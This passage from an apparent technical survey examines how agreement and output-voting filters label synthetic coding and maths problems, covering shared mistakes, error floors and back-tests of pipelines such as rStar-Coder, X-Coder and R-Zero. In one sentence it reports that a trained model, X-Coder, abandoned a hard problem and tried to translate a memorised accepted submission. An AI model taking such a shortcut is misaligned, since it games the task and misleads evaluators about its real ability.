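The left side is the chance that a new test favours the correct program, and the right side is the chance that it favours the wrong one. With the default values these are 0.18 and 0.07, so adding tests helps, but slowly. Wang and colleagues' exponential bound reaches 99% only at about 3,000 tests.

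The inequality reverses if fewer than one test in seven is right, or if 30% of tests are right but wrong programs pass wrong tests more than about 26% of the time. In either case, each extra test makes the wrong program more likely to win. The obvious cause is a misreading that programs and tests share.

Sample size affects CodeT differently. Chen and colleagues hold the tests fixed and let the number of programs grow. Each group's share of the programs then approaches its expected value, so the group with the highest expected score is certain to win. CodeT's chance of error goes to 0 if correct programs are common enough and to 1 if they are too rare. A larger sample therefore removes the effect of luck but not any systematic advantage that a wrong group has.

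### The threshold with four tests

A small example shows how common right programs have to be. It has three right tests and one wrong one, with the default values θ1 = 0.4 and θ0 = 0.1. Right programs make up a share θx of all programs and pass three tests, so their score, share times tests passed, is 3θx. The table gives the corresponding figures for each kind of rival group, except programs that pass nothing, and its shares are of wrong programs only.

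| Tests that the group passes | Share of wrong programs | Share times tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| one particular right test | 12.96% | 0.130 |
| two particular right tests | 8.64% | 0.173 |
| the wrong test only | 2.16% | 0.022 |
| one particular right test and the wrong one | 1.44% | 0.029 |
| two particular right tests and the wrong one | 0.96% | 0.029 |
| all four tests | 0.64% | 0.026 |

The strongest rivals pass two of the right tests. Their share is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.0864 of the wrong programs, which make up 1 − θx of the total. By the paper's Lemma 4.2, CodeT fails in the limit when

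2 × 0.0864 (1 − θx) > 3θx

This holds when θx is below 0.1728 / 3.1728, or about 5.4%. With the square root that CodeT uses in its experiments, the threshold is about 3.7%.

The lemma counts only right programs in the correct group, but some wrong programs also pass exactly the three right tests. These make up 0.4³ × 0.9, or 5.76%, of the wrong programs, and they can't be told apart from the right ones in the matrix. Counting them raises the group's score enough that CodeT would select it however rare right programs were, given unlimited samples. But if fewer than 5.4% of all programs were right, most of the programs in the group would be wrong.

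| Right programs among all samples | Right programs within the selected group |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 5.4% | 50% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 50% | 95% |

In this case, all the labels in the selected suite would be correct, but the suite would be weak, with only three tests. At the lower rates, the stored solution would probably be wrong. More correct tests would remove most of the hidden programs. At the same rate, only 0.01% of wrong programs would pass ten correct tests.

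The threshold is low under the paper's assumptions because four tests allow 16 patterns of passing and failing, and wrong programs spread over all of them. Suppose instead that every wrong program contains the same mistake and passes two right tests and the wrong one. The right programs and the wrong programs then each pass three tests, so CodeT returns whichever group is larger. It returns the right programs only if they make up more than half of the sample, so the threshold rises from 5.4% to 50% even though the number of tests passed hasn't changed.

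### When solvers share a mistake

The effect of shared mistakes is easier to see when each solver gives a single final answer. In this example, which uses invented numbers, four solvers each have a 70% chance of being right on every problem. A wrong solver picks one of ten wrong values at random, so each solver has a 3% chance of giving any particular wrong value. A filter keeps the answer only if all four agree.

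If the solvers err independently, all four give the right answer on 0.7^4 of the problems, or 24%. They all give the same wrong answer on 10 × 0.03^4 of the problems, or 0.0008%. About one kept answer in 30,000 is wrong.

Now suppose all solvers make the same mistake on 5% of the problems, perhaps because the wording misleads them, and the other 95% are as before. The solvers then agree on a wrong answer for 5% of all problems and on the right answer for 0.95 × 24%, or 22.8%, so about 18% of the kept answers are wrong. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of solvers.

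| Solvers that must all agree | Wrong among kept answers, independent errors | Wrong among kept answers, shared mistake on 5% of problems | Problems kept, with the shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 11% | 52% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 18% | 28% |
| 8 | practically none | 48% | 10% |
| 16 | practically none | 94% | 5% |

Requiring more solvers to agree makes the result worse because it removes only right answers. Each extra solver has a 30% chance of getting an ordinary problem wrong and breaking the agreement. The solvers always agree on the misleading problems, so all of those stay in. Out of 100 problems, the filter keeps five wrong answers with either four or eight solvers, while the number of right answers it keeps falls from about 23 to about five.

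A majority vote can still be right when some solvers slip. With many solvers at 70% accuracy, the majority is almost always right on the ordinary 95% of problems and always wrong on the other 5%, so the error rate approaches 5%. A threshold between the two rules gives a similar result. If at least 60% of 16 solvers must agree, as in rStar-Coder's rule, the filter keeps 83% of the problems in this model, and 6% of those have wrong answers.

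Assuming that all ordinary problems are equally hard exaggerates the harm from unanimity. Real problems vary in difficulty, and solvers agree on the easy ones. Suppose every solver gets half of the ordinary problems right, and each solver has a 40% chance of being right on each of the others. Average accuracy is still 70%, but the share of wrong answers among unanimous ones is 9.3% with four solvers and 9.5% with eight, so it levels off instead of climbing towards 100%. Studies with known answers, discussed later, measure how many unanimous answers are wrong in practice.

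The error rate also depends on how often solvers give the shared wrong answer to misleading problems. If each solver does so only 60% of the time, and ordinary problems are again equally difficult, requiring unanimity helps because solvers agree less often on the mistake than on right answers to ordinary problems. With four solvers, 2.8% of unanimous answers are wrong, and with eight, 1.5% are. A majority of a large group would still be wrong on all the misleading problems, so its error rate stays near 5%. Which rule is safer therefore depends on how often solvers share the mistake, which a builder can't measure without knowing the true answers.

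*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect in police line-ups. Using error rates from experiments with witnesses, it assumes an even prior chance of guilt and a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Under these assumptions, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. After the first few, each further identification lowers it, because a biased line-up becomes the better explanation for such complete agreement. The probability of guilt falls back towards 50%, because identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence either way, whereas the probability of a correct answer in the solver model falls towards zero, because the shared mistake always produces a wrong answer.

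*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule for majority votes. As the number of solvers grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that a shared circumstance pushes each solver's accuracy below 50%. If the circumstance lowers accuracy only from 70% to 55%, a large enough vote is still almost certain to be right. In the illustrative model, accuracy falls to zero on 5% of the problems, so the chance of a wrong majority cannot drop below 5%.

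An ordinary correlation coefficient can make this danger look small. In the illustrative model, the correlation between two solvers being right is only about 0.10. The formula for effective sample size in *Odds Law* implies that even an unlimited number of such solvers produces a vote share no steadier than that of about ten independent ones. This figure does not reveal the 5% of problems where every solver is wrong.

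The floor can also come from a shared factor that varies smoothly, such as difficulty. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives one for questions with two possible answers. If each model has accuracy p and the correlation of the factors behind their errors is ρ, the error of an unlimited majority is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Any correlation above zero leaves some error, because a normally distributed factor is occasionally bad enough to push accuracy below one half. With correlations measured between open models from different families, *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates that an unlimited majority of solvers with 80% accuracy would keep between 21% and 90% of a single solver's error. Its error rate would thus be between about 4% and 18%.

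Having many possible answers helps only if the wrong answers tend to differ from one another. In the illustrative model, two independent wrong answers match 10% of the time. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that switching on a model's reasoning mode made wrong answers match more often in all ten comparisons.

### Partial agreement

CodeT and B4 put two programs in the same group only if they pass exactly the same tests. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) compares this with partial similarity, where two programs that behave alike on 18 of 20 tests count as 90% similar. Each program then gets support from every other one in proportion to their similarity.

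Menet and colleagues prove that the partial measure is much steadier than the exact one. Suppose a model samples m test suites. The exact measure counts two programs as agreeing only if they match on every test in every suite, so one mismatch makes the result a no. The partial measure averages over all the tests. Menet and colleagues define an estimate's signal-to-noise ratio as its squared mean divided by its variance, and the partial measure's ratio is at least m² times the exact measure's. With ten suites, it is at least 100 times as high.

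A steady estimate can still be wrong. An estimator that always returned 0.5 would have no variance but would be useless. Menet and colleagues checked how well two versions of test counting ranked programs by their true correctness. The exact version counts only the suites a program passes completely, and the partial version uses the share of tests passed. With five suites on recent LeetCode puzzles, the rank correlation was 0.86 for the exact version and 0.80 for the partial one. The exact version was also slightly ahead on the other two datasets.

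The partial versions nonetheless selected correct programs more often than the exact versions in most comparisons. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on quantum-programming problems, the partial form of CodeT chose correctly 54.1% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the exact form and 42.0% for a random choice. The advantage is more doubtful for certifying answer keys, because partial scoring gives a program with one bug support from every correct program it resembles, and a stored solution with one bug is still wrong.

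### Whether programs and tests agree on what is right

A model's samples can be used to estimate whether a program is right, either by the chance that another sampled program behaves identically or by the chance that the program passes a whole sampled test suite. Menet and colleagues call a model code-test calibrated if these two chances are always equal. A selector could then count either matching programs or passed test suites, with no difference in expectation.

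The experiment used three open models on three datasets, with ten programs and ten test suites sampled per problem. Counting tests was more accurate than counting matching programs throughout, so the models are not calibrated in this sense. For GPT-OSS-120B on the quantum problems, the partial version of test counting was right 54.1% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the partial version of program counting.

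This need not contradict the theorem that counting passed tests fails as wrong programs accumulate, because the theorem describes a growing number of programs. Here there were only ten, with roughly 100 tests for some of the models. Simple test counting also matched or beat B4 under those conditions. With the open model Qwen3-235B, it scored 35.4% against B4's 33.2% on BigCodeBench-Hard and 63.2% against 60.6% on the quantum problems, and the two were level on the LeetCode puzzles.

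Calibration can be checked without known answers, but it would be a weak sign of quality. If a misreading were equally common among programs and test suites, both sides would give it the same estimate, so the model could be perfectly calibrated on that problem and still wrong. A mismatch between the two estimates does show that at least one is off.

### Ambiguity that running code can't remove

Menet and colleagues also study what happens when a model runs its programs, reads the results and tries again. They treat this loop as Thompson sampling, a strategy that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one given the evidence so far. Their measure of failure is regret, the total shortfall compared with giving the best answer in every round. After T rounds, the expected regret is at most

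c √(T × Γ) + T × Δ

The constant c depends on how many answers are possible, and Γ measures the accumulated uncertainty about things that running code can reveal, such as how a library behaves. As the number of rounds grows, the first term's average per round shrinks towards zero, while the second's stays at Δ. Δ is the loss that remains when a model knows everything about the execution environment but the description still allows more than one reading. Running code can't remove this loss because it doesn't reveal which reading the problem's author intended.

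They estimate Δ by comparing two versions of the loop after ten rounds. In one, the model gets results from the benchmark's true tests, and in the other, from tests it wrote itself. With Qwen3-235B, the gap was 30.7 percentage points on BigCodeBench-Hard, 16.1 on the quantum problems and about zero on the LeetCode puzzles, whose descriptions usually include worked input-output examples. With MiniMax M2.7, another open model, the gap was 5.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues from GitHub.

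These gaps probably overstate how ambiguous the descriptions are. A description is equally ambiguous for every model, yet GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.1 gained almost nothing from their own tests on any of the three benchmarks, even though results from the true tests helped them. Some of the gap must come from poor test writing. Menet and colleagues also caution that real models only approximate Thompson sampling, so the bound describes their behaviour only loosely.

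An experiment with clearer problem descriptions supports the idea that ambiguity plays a role. Menet and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the hidden tests and had it add a description of them, with input-output examples, to each quantum problem. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose by 7.1 points over ten rounds with self-written tests, compared with 3.2 points without the added descriptions.

The same runs show how agreement can grow without accuracy. Menet and colleagues tracked how often successive programs from Qwen3-235B behaved identically.

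| Problems | Agreement, round 4 | Agreement, round 10 | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 56% | 73% | 33% | 33% |
| Quantum programming | 77% | 88% | 53% | 56% |
| LeetCode puzzles | 75% | 89% | 25% | 72% |

Agreement and accuracy both rose on the LeetCode puzzles, but on BigCodeBench-Hard the programs converged while the share of correct ones stayed at a third. Each attempt drew on summaries of earlier attempts, so these programs were less independent than the separate samples most filters use. A pipeline that lets solvers revise their work before voting has the same weakness, because the revisions can lead them to agree on a wrong answer.

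## Tests of voted outputs on programming problems with known answers

Developers of synthetic programming problems now usually get their test labels by output voting. A model writes only the test inputs, many sampled programs run on each input, and the most common output becomes the label. In CodeT, the model wrote both the input and the expected output, so it had to do the whole calculation in text, where one mistake can make the label wrong. A program does the calculation exactly, so a voted label is wrong only if the programs that produced it are wrong.

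A back-test measures how often that happens by running the filter on problems whose known answers are hidden from it, then comparing those answers with the labels.

### rStar-Coder's rule and its back-test

In the *rStar-Coder* pipeline, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes two short programs for each problem. One generates random inputs of a chosen size, and the other checks that an input obeys the limits in the problem statement. The sizes, such as the number of items in a list, range from 1 to 100,000. When GPT-4o wrote inputs directly, none had a size above 1,000.

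QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, writes the 16 programs that run on these inputs. At the 60% threshold, ten of them must return identical outputs on all 50 or more inputs. At the 40% threshold for hard problems, seven are enough, even if the other nine disagree with them. The pipeline then stores the fastest of the agreeing solutions.

*rStar-Coder* tested voting on 64 problems written by human experts, with 3,150 test inputs in total, and ran the reference solutions to get the true outputs. The voted output matched the true output for 96.8% of the inputs. When GPT-4o wrote the inputs and outputs together, only 12.7% of its outputs were correct.

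An error rate of 3.2% amounts to about 100 wrong labels. With about 49 inputs per problem, two completely misjudged problems would account for nearly all of them. The errors could also be spread over dozens of problems, and the published figure doesn't distinguish these cases. If two problems were misjudged, the true share of misjudged problems could be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence.

The back-test also took a separate vote on each input, whereas the production pipeline requires the same programs to agree on all inputs. If three programs each fail on a different input, separate votes still give the right label every time, because the other two programs outvote the one that fails. The production rule would discard the problem, because no two programs agree on every input. Because this rule is stricter, the labels it kept on the same 64 problems would probably have been more accurate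 than 96.8%. But the pipeline applies it to problems written by a model, and the back-test included none of those.

### How much running the programs adds

The better method ran programs, but it also took a vote and used a stronger solver, so running programs doesn't account for all of the gap between 12.7% and 96.8%. On LiveCodeBench, QwQ-32B solves 63.4% of the problems and GPT-4o solves 30.0%.

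*DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison, using GPT-4 Turbo in every role. For each of 442 LiveCodeBench problems, the model is given the problem and an input and must give the correct output. The paper's own method, DuET, produces outputs by two routes. In the first, the model writes a program, which a computer runs. In the second, it writes pseudocode (an outline of a program in ordinary language) and works through the steps itself. Each route produces ten outputs, and DuET chooses the answer by a vote over all 20, giving a route's outputs more weight if they are unanimous.

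| How GPT-4 Turbo produced the label | Labels right |
|---|---|
| One direct prediction | 65.8% |
| Most common of ten direct predictions | 74.2% |
| One generated program | 69.4% |
| Most common output of ten programs | 75.5% |
| DuET: ten programs and ten pseudocode simulations | 81.1% |

When both methods use voting, running programs beats direct prediction by only 1.3 points. On a smaller set of 76 recent problems, running programs scored higher than direct prediction with Llama 3.1 8B (46.3% against 34.0%) but lower with Mistral Large (55.7% against 59.2%). Input size probably explains much of the difference from the rStar-Coder result, because a program can process a list of 100,000 numbers and a model can hardly do that without running code. Han and colleagues found that simulating pseudocode often beat running code when the program executed up to about 100 lines, but got worse on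 longer runs.

DuET's advantage comes from combining methods that fail in different ways. Han and colleagues split the results on the 76 recent problems by whether the generated code was correct. When it was, running it always gave the right output, while simulating pseudocode was right 86.7% of the time and DuET 97.3%. When the code was faulty, the figures were 39.4%, 53.9% and 51.1%. Compared with running the code, DuET therefore loses 2.7 percentage points when the code is correct and gains 11.7 when it is faulty. DuET also uses twice as many outputs as the other voting methods, but the extra outputs alone don't explain the gain, because a mix of simulated code and simulated pseudocode reached only 73.6%.

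An error rate of 19% is still far too high for an answer key. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so the differences between the methods are more informative than the error rates themselves.

Another experiment suggests that a model should not see a candidate program when it writes expected outputs. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had models write ten complete tests per problem and used them to rank solutions of varying quality to HumanEval problems. Tests from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, ranked the best solution first 83.8% of the time, but only 73.6% when the model's prompt included a solution that might be wrong. All five models tested did worse when shown a solution, and Ficek and colleagues found that they tended to follow it even when told not to. The experiment measured ranking, so it doesn't show how many expected outputs were wrong.

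### X-Coder's vote and its selected solution

Wu and colleagues describe the strict form of X-Coder's procedure as follows.

1. Run all candidate programs on every input, and take the most common output for each input as its label.
2. Sort the tests by the size of their input files. The smallest quarter gets a weight of 1, the next quarters get 2 and 3, and the largest gets 4.
3. Split the tests at random into two halves.
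4. Find the program with the highest weighted score on one half.
5. Find the program with the highest unweighted score on the other half. If it is the same program, store it along with the tests from the first half. If not, discard the problem.

The held-out half guards against a program that did well by luck, but it does little against a shared mistake, because the same programs voted on the labels in both halves. If five of eight programs misread a problem in the same way, their outputs win the vote wherever the misreading changes the output. The wrong labels then end up in both halves, and one of the five will probably score highest on both.

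Han and colleagues found signs of this weakness when they used voted labels to choose among programs. With Llama 3.1 8B on 554 easy LiveCodeBench problems, labels from executed code picked out a correct program 48.6% of the time, compared with 54.2% for CodeT's labels and 55.9% for labels from simulated pseudocode. They suggest that labels derived from the candidates add little when most candidates are right and mislead when most are wrong.

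X-Coder's back-test used 500 problems, each with 20 true tests, from a verified part of TACO, a collection of human contest problems. Wu and colleagues sampled the programs from R1-0528, a version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Programs per problem | Voted labels that were wrong | True tests that the selected solution failed | Selected solutions that failed at least one true test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.61% | 8.21% | 15.8% |
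| 8 | 5.27% | 7.85% | 15.0% |
| 16 | 4.87% | 7.50% | 14.2% |

Going from four programs to 16 removed only about one wrong label in eight. On the CodeChef problems in the sample, label accuracy stayed at 92.80% throughout. If every program had the same independent chance of error on every label, the error rate would have fallen from 5.6% with four programs to about 1% with eight and 0.05% with 16, even if all wrong programs gave the same wrong output. The remaining errors must therefore be concentrated on inputs where most of R1's programs fail together, or where the stored output isn't the only valid one.

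The main figures may also be too favourable. The main back-test gives an accuracy of 94.39% for voting with four R1 programs. In a separate comparison of single-model with mixed-model voting, which also used 500 problems from the verified part of TACO, Wu and colleagues report only 89.91% for four R1 programs. They don't explain why the error rate is nearly twice as high, at 10.1% rather than 5.6%.

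It also doesn't report how many of the 500 suites contained a wrong label. As calculated earlier, the share could be anywhere from about 5% to 66%. The wrong solutions among those selected each failed about half of their tests on average. If wrong labels cluster as strongly, about 10% of the suites are affected.

The selected solution gave a wrong output more often than the vote did, which makes sense because a vote can correct mistakes that differ from program to program. On the 500 problems, 15% of solutions failed at least one true test, with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the improvement from 15.8% to 14.2% could be chance.

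The pass rates correspond exactly to 421, 425 and 429 of the 500 problems, which suggests that the 15% comes from a back-test that discarded none of them. The strict rule would have discarded some. It might have removed more of the wrong solutions than the right ones, but the results don't show whether it would.

Twenty true tests can also miss a bug. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, describe two programs that a benchmark had accepted as correct for the same problem, which asks for the highest score from repeatedly removing neighbouring pairs of numbers. On a new legal input of seven numbers, one returned 159 and the other returned 167 because it ignored the rule that the numbers must be neighbours when they are removed. If TACO contains such cases, the true share of wrong solutions is above 15%.

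### The inputs on which programs vote

The TACO back-test used inputs from the dataset's own tests, but in production a model has to generate them. Wu and colleagues tested this step on CodeContests problems, where an accepted solution is available. The accepted solution passed 87.9% of the tests when a model wrote programs that built the inputs with a library for contest data, and 77.4% when a model listed the inputs directly. Even the better method's error rate of 12.1% was more than twice the rate on TACO with the same model family. The inputs may not be the only cause, since the datasets differ, but any label for an illegal input is meaningless because the input has no correct output.

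The method with the less accurate tests also had higher agreement among programs, 82.0% compared with 78.8%, so ranking the two methods by agreement would have favoured the worse one. Easy inputs are a likely reason for the higher agreement, because programs that differ on large or unusual cases often return the same output on small ones.

Ma and colleagues measured how much the choice of inputs matters for picking a program. They had Qwen3-30B, an open reasoning model, write 64 programs per problem and selected the one whose output most often matched the most common output. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 inputs from the official tests gave much better selections than 64 random ones. With 512 random inputs, the selected program was right on 70.2% of these problems, compared with 62.8% for a random pick. They then trained a model to search for inputs on which two programs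 give different outputs. With inputs from that model, the figure rose to 74.5%.

Agreement on 50 inputs is stronger evidence of correctness if the inputs were chosen to expose differences between the programs. The rStar-Coder pipeline varies the size of its inputs, which exposes slow programs and some bugs, but random data of any size can miss a special case.

### Agreement among human-written programs

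*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies an agreement rule to programs written by people. Its dataset, HardTests, covers 26,600 existing contest problems. For each problem, the pipeline collects up to eight human solutions, starting with the most reliable sources, and runs them on generated inputs. If two solutions give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, the pipeline accepts the problem and uses the agreed outputs as labels.

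Two programs are far fewer than the ten rStar-Coder requires, but most of these human solutions have already passed some set of tests. They can still be wrong. For 6.6% of the 32,500 problems He et al. attempted, every available solution was wrong.

The finished suites were evaluated on programs whose correctness was known from official tests or the contest website. The figures are averages over four difficulty levels.

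| Source of the programs | Correct programs that the suite rejected | Wrong programs among those it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.3% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 4.7% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| People | 7.0% | 20.9% |

These percentages count programs, so they aren't directly comparable to the 3.2% and 5.27% for labels. A program must pass the whole suite, so the first column is closer to an error rate for suites, although faulty output checks can also contribute to it. It ranges from 3.5% to 8.3%, somewhat below the roughly 10% for X-Coder's suites. The second column mostly reflects weak tests. Human solutions make the labels more reliable, but many wrong programs still pass the tests.

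Synthetic problems have no human solutions, so He and colleagues tried another substitute. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a brute-force program, which tries every possibility regardless of speed, and ran it on small inputs to get the labels. One AtCoder problem asks whether two rows of letters and wildcards can be made to match by reordering each row and replacing each wildcard with one of seven letters. Claude couldn't solve the problem directly, but its brute-force program tried every replacement and gave the right output for every test. The number of combinations grows so fast that the method works only for rows of up to about ten characters.

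On 165 AtCoder problems with 50 programs each, the brute-force suites rejected 2.2% of the correct programs and accepted 17.7% of the wrong ones. When Claude wrote complete tests and a stronger solver's program filtered them, the resulting suites rejected 2.6% of the correct programs and accepted 32.5% of the wrong ones. Directly written labels can therefore be fairly accurate on easier problems after filtering, which is another reason not to generalise from the 12.7%. The brute-force method needs no vote because a simple program has fewer places for a bug, but it doesn't catch errors caused by the model misunderstanding the question.

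### Tasks with several valid outputs

Voting normally compares outputs as text, which works only if each input has one correct output written in one way. He et al. found that 25.4% of the problems in their dataset need a special checker, a function that decides whether an output is acceptable.

One Codeforces problem, for example, gives two limits and asks for two different numbers between them, the second divisible by the first. For the limits 3 and 10, "3 6", "3 9", "4 8" and "5 10" are all valid answers. Many programs will probably print the lower limit and its double, since that works whenever a solution exists. The vote would then make "3 6" the label, and an exact comparison would reject a program that prints "4 8".

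If the programs choose different answers, the rStar-Coder rule discards the problem, but X-Coder's vote still uses the most common output as the label, however few programs produced it. Few programs are likely to agree here, because one test input can contain up to 1,000 pairs of limits, and two outputs differ if even one choice differs.

Formatting differences can also cause correct answers to be rejected. An AtCoder problem asks for one number divided by another, with an error of at most 0.001. A correct program that printed ten decimal places passed the official tests but failed TACO's, which compare text. In a vote, "0.5" and "0.5000000000" would count as different answers. TACO's tests reject 24.6% of GPT-4o's correct programs, compared with 3.5% for HardTests, and missing checkers are one cause.

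Some checkers make the label unnecessary. For the divisibility problem, a checker only has to confirm that the two numbers are within the limits, that they differ, and that one divides the other evenly. Other checkers still need the label, as in a problem that asks programs to direct every undirected edge in a network so that no path leads back to its start, or to answer "NO" if this is impossible. The checker can test a proposed arrangement, but it relies on the label to determine whether one exists. If most programs wrongly answer "NO", the vote still produces a bad key.

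In HardTests, GPT-4o decides whether a problem needs a checker and, if so, writes it. The prompt includes a correct solution and a warning that a problem may need a checker even if its statement never mentions multiple answers. A synthetic problem has no known correct solution to include.

Ma and colleagues instead drop any input on which many reference solutions disagree, and note that such disagreement often signals a problem with several valid outputs. This avoids some bad labels, but not those where all the solutions follow the same convention. A back-test that compares text also fails to catch these. Suppose "3 6" and "4 8" are both valid outputs. If the vote and the reference solution both give "3 6", the back-test counts the label as right, although the key would reject "4 8". If the vote gives "4 8" and the reference solution gives "3 6", the back-test counts a valid output as an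 error.

### Why known problems are easier to label

These back-tests use problems that people wrote for contests, where misleading statements draw complaints and get corrected. Problems written by a model haven't been through that process. If a problem statement can be read in two ways, programs may agree on one reading, and there may be no single correct answer to check them against. Back-tests on well-posed problems can't measure how often this happens.

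X-Coder's results suggest that its synthetic problems differ considerably from TACO's. On TACO, 85% of the selected solutions passed every true test. On the synthetic problems, Wu and colleagues report that only 23.66% passed every voted test and about 30% passed fewer than two in five. One would expect a higher pass rate on voted tests than on true ones, since the pipeline picks solutions that fit the voted labels. However, the paper also presents these percentages as R1's single-attempt results, so they may not describe selected solutions at all. GPT-5, a stronger model, passed every voted test on 67% of the tasks in one attempt, which suggests that R1's limits explain much of the low figure and wrong labels only part of it.

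The synthetic problems are probably also harder. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate difficulty on the Codeforces scale, and it rated 90.4% of a sample of 1,000 synthetic tasks at 2400 or 2600. Only 18.5% of the rated CodeContests problems have those ratings. The classifier was right 84% of the time on human-written problems, so the estimate is coarse.

Voting is much less reliable on hard problems. Ma and colleagues report that on OJBench, a set of problems from national and university contests, voting on random inputs selected a correct program from Qwen3-30B's samples for 99.5% of the easy problems, 82.7% of the medium ones and 11.9% of the hard ones. They selected a program for every problem, whereas a filter would discard many of the hard ones. Even so, the average accuracy in a back-test on mostly easy problems could be far too high an estimate for a harder dataset.

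Memory may help the solvers as well. TACO appeared in 2023, and solutions to contest problems are easy to find online, so R1 and QwQ-32B may have seen many of the answers in training. Wu and colleagues saw X-Coder, which learned from R1's worked solutions, give up on a hard problem and try to translate what it described as a known accepted submission from C++ into Python. Neither they nor the *rStar-Coder* team compare older problems with ones published after the solver's training data ends. Han and colleagues do make this comparison, and DuET's accuracy with GPT-4 Turbo was 81.6% on the 76 problems from 2024 and 81.1% on the full set. This is reassuring for their test, but 76 problems are too few to rule out a difference of several points, and neither pipeline uses GPT-4 Turbo as its solver.

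On new problems, memorization could even make the vote less accurate. The *rStar-Coder* pipeline makes many of its problems by changing the story or constraints of an existing one. If the solvers have memorized the original and fail to account for the change, they may all return the original's answer.

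## Tests of agreement among solvers on final answers

The answer key for a mathematics or science problem is usually a single final answer, with no program to run on further inputs. If the problem is new, an automatic filter can only compare that answer with other answers to the same problem.

The simplest comparison is self-consistency, in which a pipeline samples several worked solutions from one model, ignores the reasoning and takes the most common final answer. This catches slips that vary from sample to sample, such as a dropped minus sign, but not a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one problem in 80% of its samples, and the same wrong answer to another in 80%. For either problem, two samples will agree on the usual answer 64% of the time and three samples 51% of the time, so drawing more samples doesn't help to tell the two problems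 apart.

Comparing answers from different models can also catch mistakes that only one of them makes. It misses mistakes caused by misleading wording or by something all the models learned.

Some problems come with an answer, for instance from the forum where someone first posted the question. If a person worked out that answer independently, a mismatch can mean that the solvers misread the problem, the person made an error, or a model changed the problem's meaning when rewriting it. If the answer came from the same model as the solutions, it is only one more sample from that model.

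Agreement is some evidence that an answer is correct. *MILES* (2026), which describes a method for storing and reusing reasoning instructions, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to label problems by self-consistency. The labels that passed its agreement filter were more accurate than the unfiltered ones on every benchmark tested. The remaining error rate depends on the solvers and the problems.

### Three training sets

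| | SAND-Math | DeepMath-103K | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the problems | DeepSeek-R1 | mostly forum questions, rewritten by GPT-4o | a model in training |
| Answers compared | two from DeepSeek-R1 | three from DeepSeek-R1, plus the source's answer if there is one | ten from the model being trained |
| Rule | both match | all match | three to seven match the most common answer |
| Yield | 75% at the agreement step | 3.3% over all steps | varies; 8,000 candidates per round |
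| Published error rate of the keys | none | none | 21%, later 37% |

In *SAND-Math*, Manem, Brahma and colleagues (2025) had R1 write 23,437 olympiad-style problems, along with a solution to each to keep the problems solvable. They then filtered the problems by using Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, to check whether two new solutions to each problem gave the same answer, without using the original one. This step kept 17,578 problems.

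After removing duplicates, Manem and colleagues had a weaker model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, attempt the remaining 16,281 problems, and kept only the 9,211 on which its answer differed from R1's. A problem therefore stays in if R1's answer is wrong and Qwen's is right. If 5% of the 16,281 answer keys (814) were wrong and Qwen matched none of them, all 814 would remain and make up 8.8% of the smaller set. Selecting for difficulty after an agreement check can therefore raise the error rate, unless the weaker model tends to make the same mistakes as R1.

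*DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) started with 2.87 million existing questions, mostly from the forum Math StackExchange, and kept 95,000. It doesn't give a separate yield for the agreement step, and the total also reflects the removal of easy questions and those that overlap with benchmarks. A rule-based program extracts and compares the final answers, so it can discard good problems when solutions format the same answer differently, as output voting does.

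They acknowledge that the set includes yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions whose answers a model could match by guessing. Three random guesses at a yes-or-no question agree a quarter of the time, and half of the agreed answers are wrong. A correct answer from the source would expose those errors, but some questions have none.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train two copies of a model together, one to write mathematics problems and the other to solve them. If p is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one, the writer's reward, before a penalty for repetitive problems, is

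1 − 2 |p − 1/2|

The reward is highest when five of the ten answers match and zero when all ten do. The pipeline keeps problems with three to seven matches. Problems with more than seven are the most likely to have correct keys, but the pipeline drops them because the solver has little left to learn from them. Huang and colleagues also see the lower limit as a useful quality check, since very low agreement often means a problem is ambiguous or its key is unreliable.

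The technology news site VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's keys, measured against a stronger model's answers, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third. Those answers can be wrong too, so the true error rates may be higher or lower than 21% and 37%. The decline came as the problem-writing model learned to produce harder problems. The filter's limits did not change, so the same level of agreement apparently became weaker evidence that a key was correct.

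### A jury of four models

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured agreement on problems with known answers. The panel was Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, from four developers. Each model solved each problem once, with the same instructions and without seeing the others' work.

The next table shows what a filter requiring all four to agree would have kept. The counts of wrong answers follow from the published percentages.

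| Test set | Problems | Unanimous | Wrong unanimous answers | Wrong among the unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1,319 | 94% | 18 or 19 | 1.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 500 | 85% | 2 | 0.5% |
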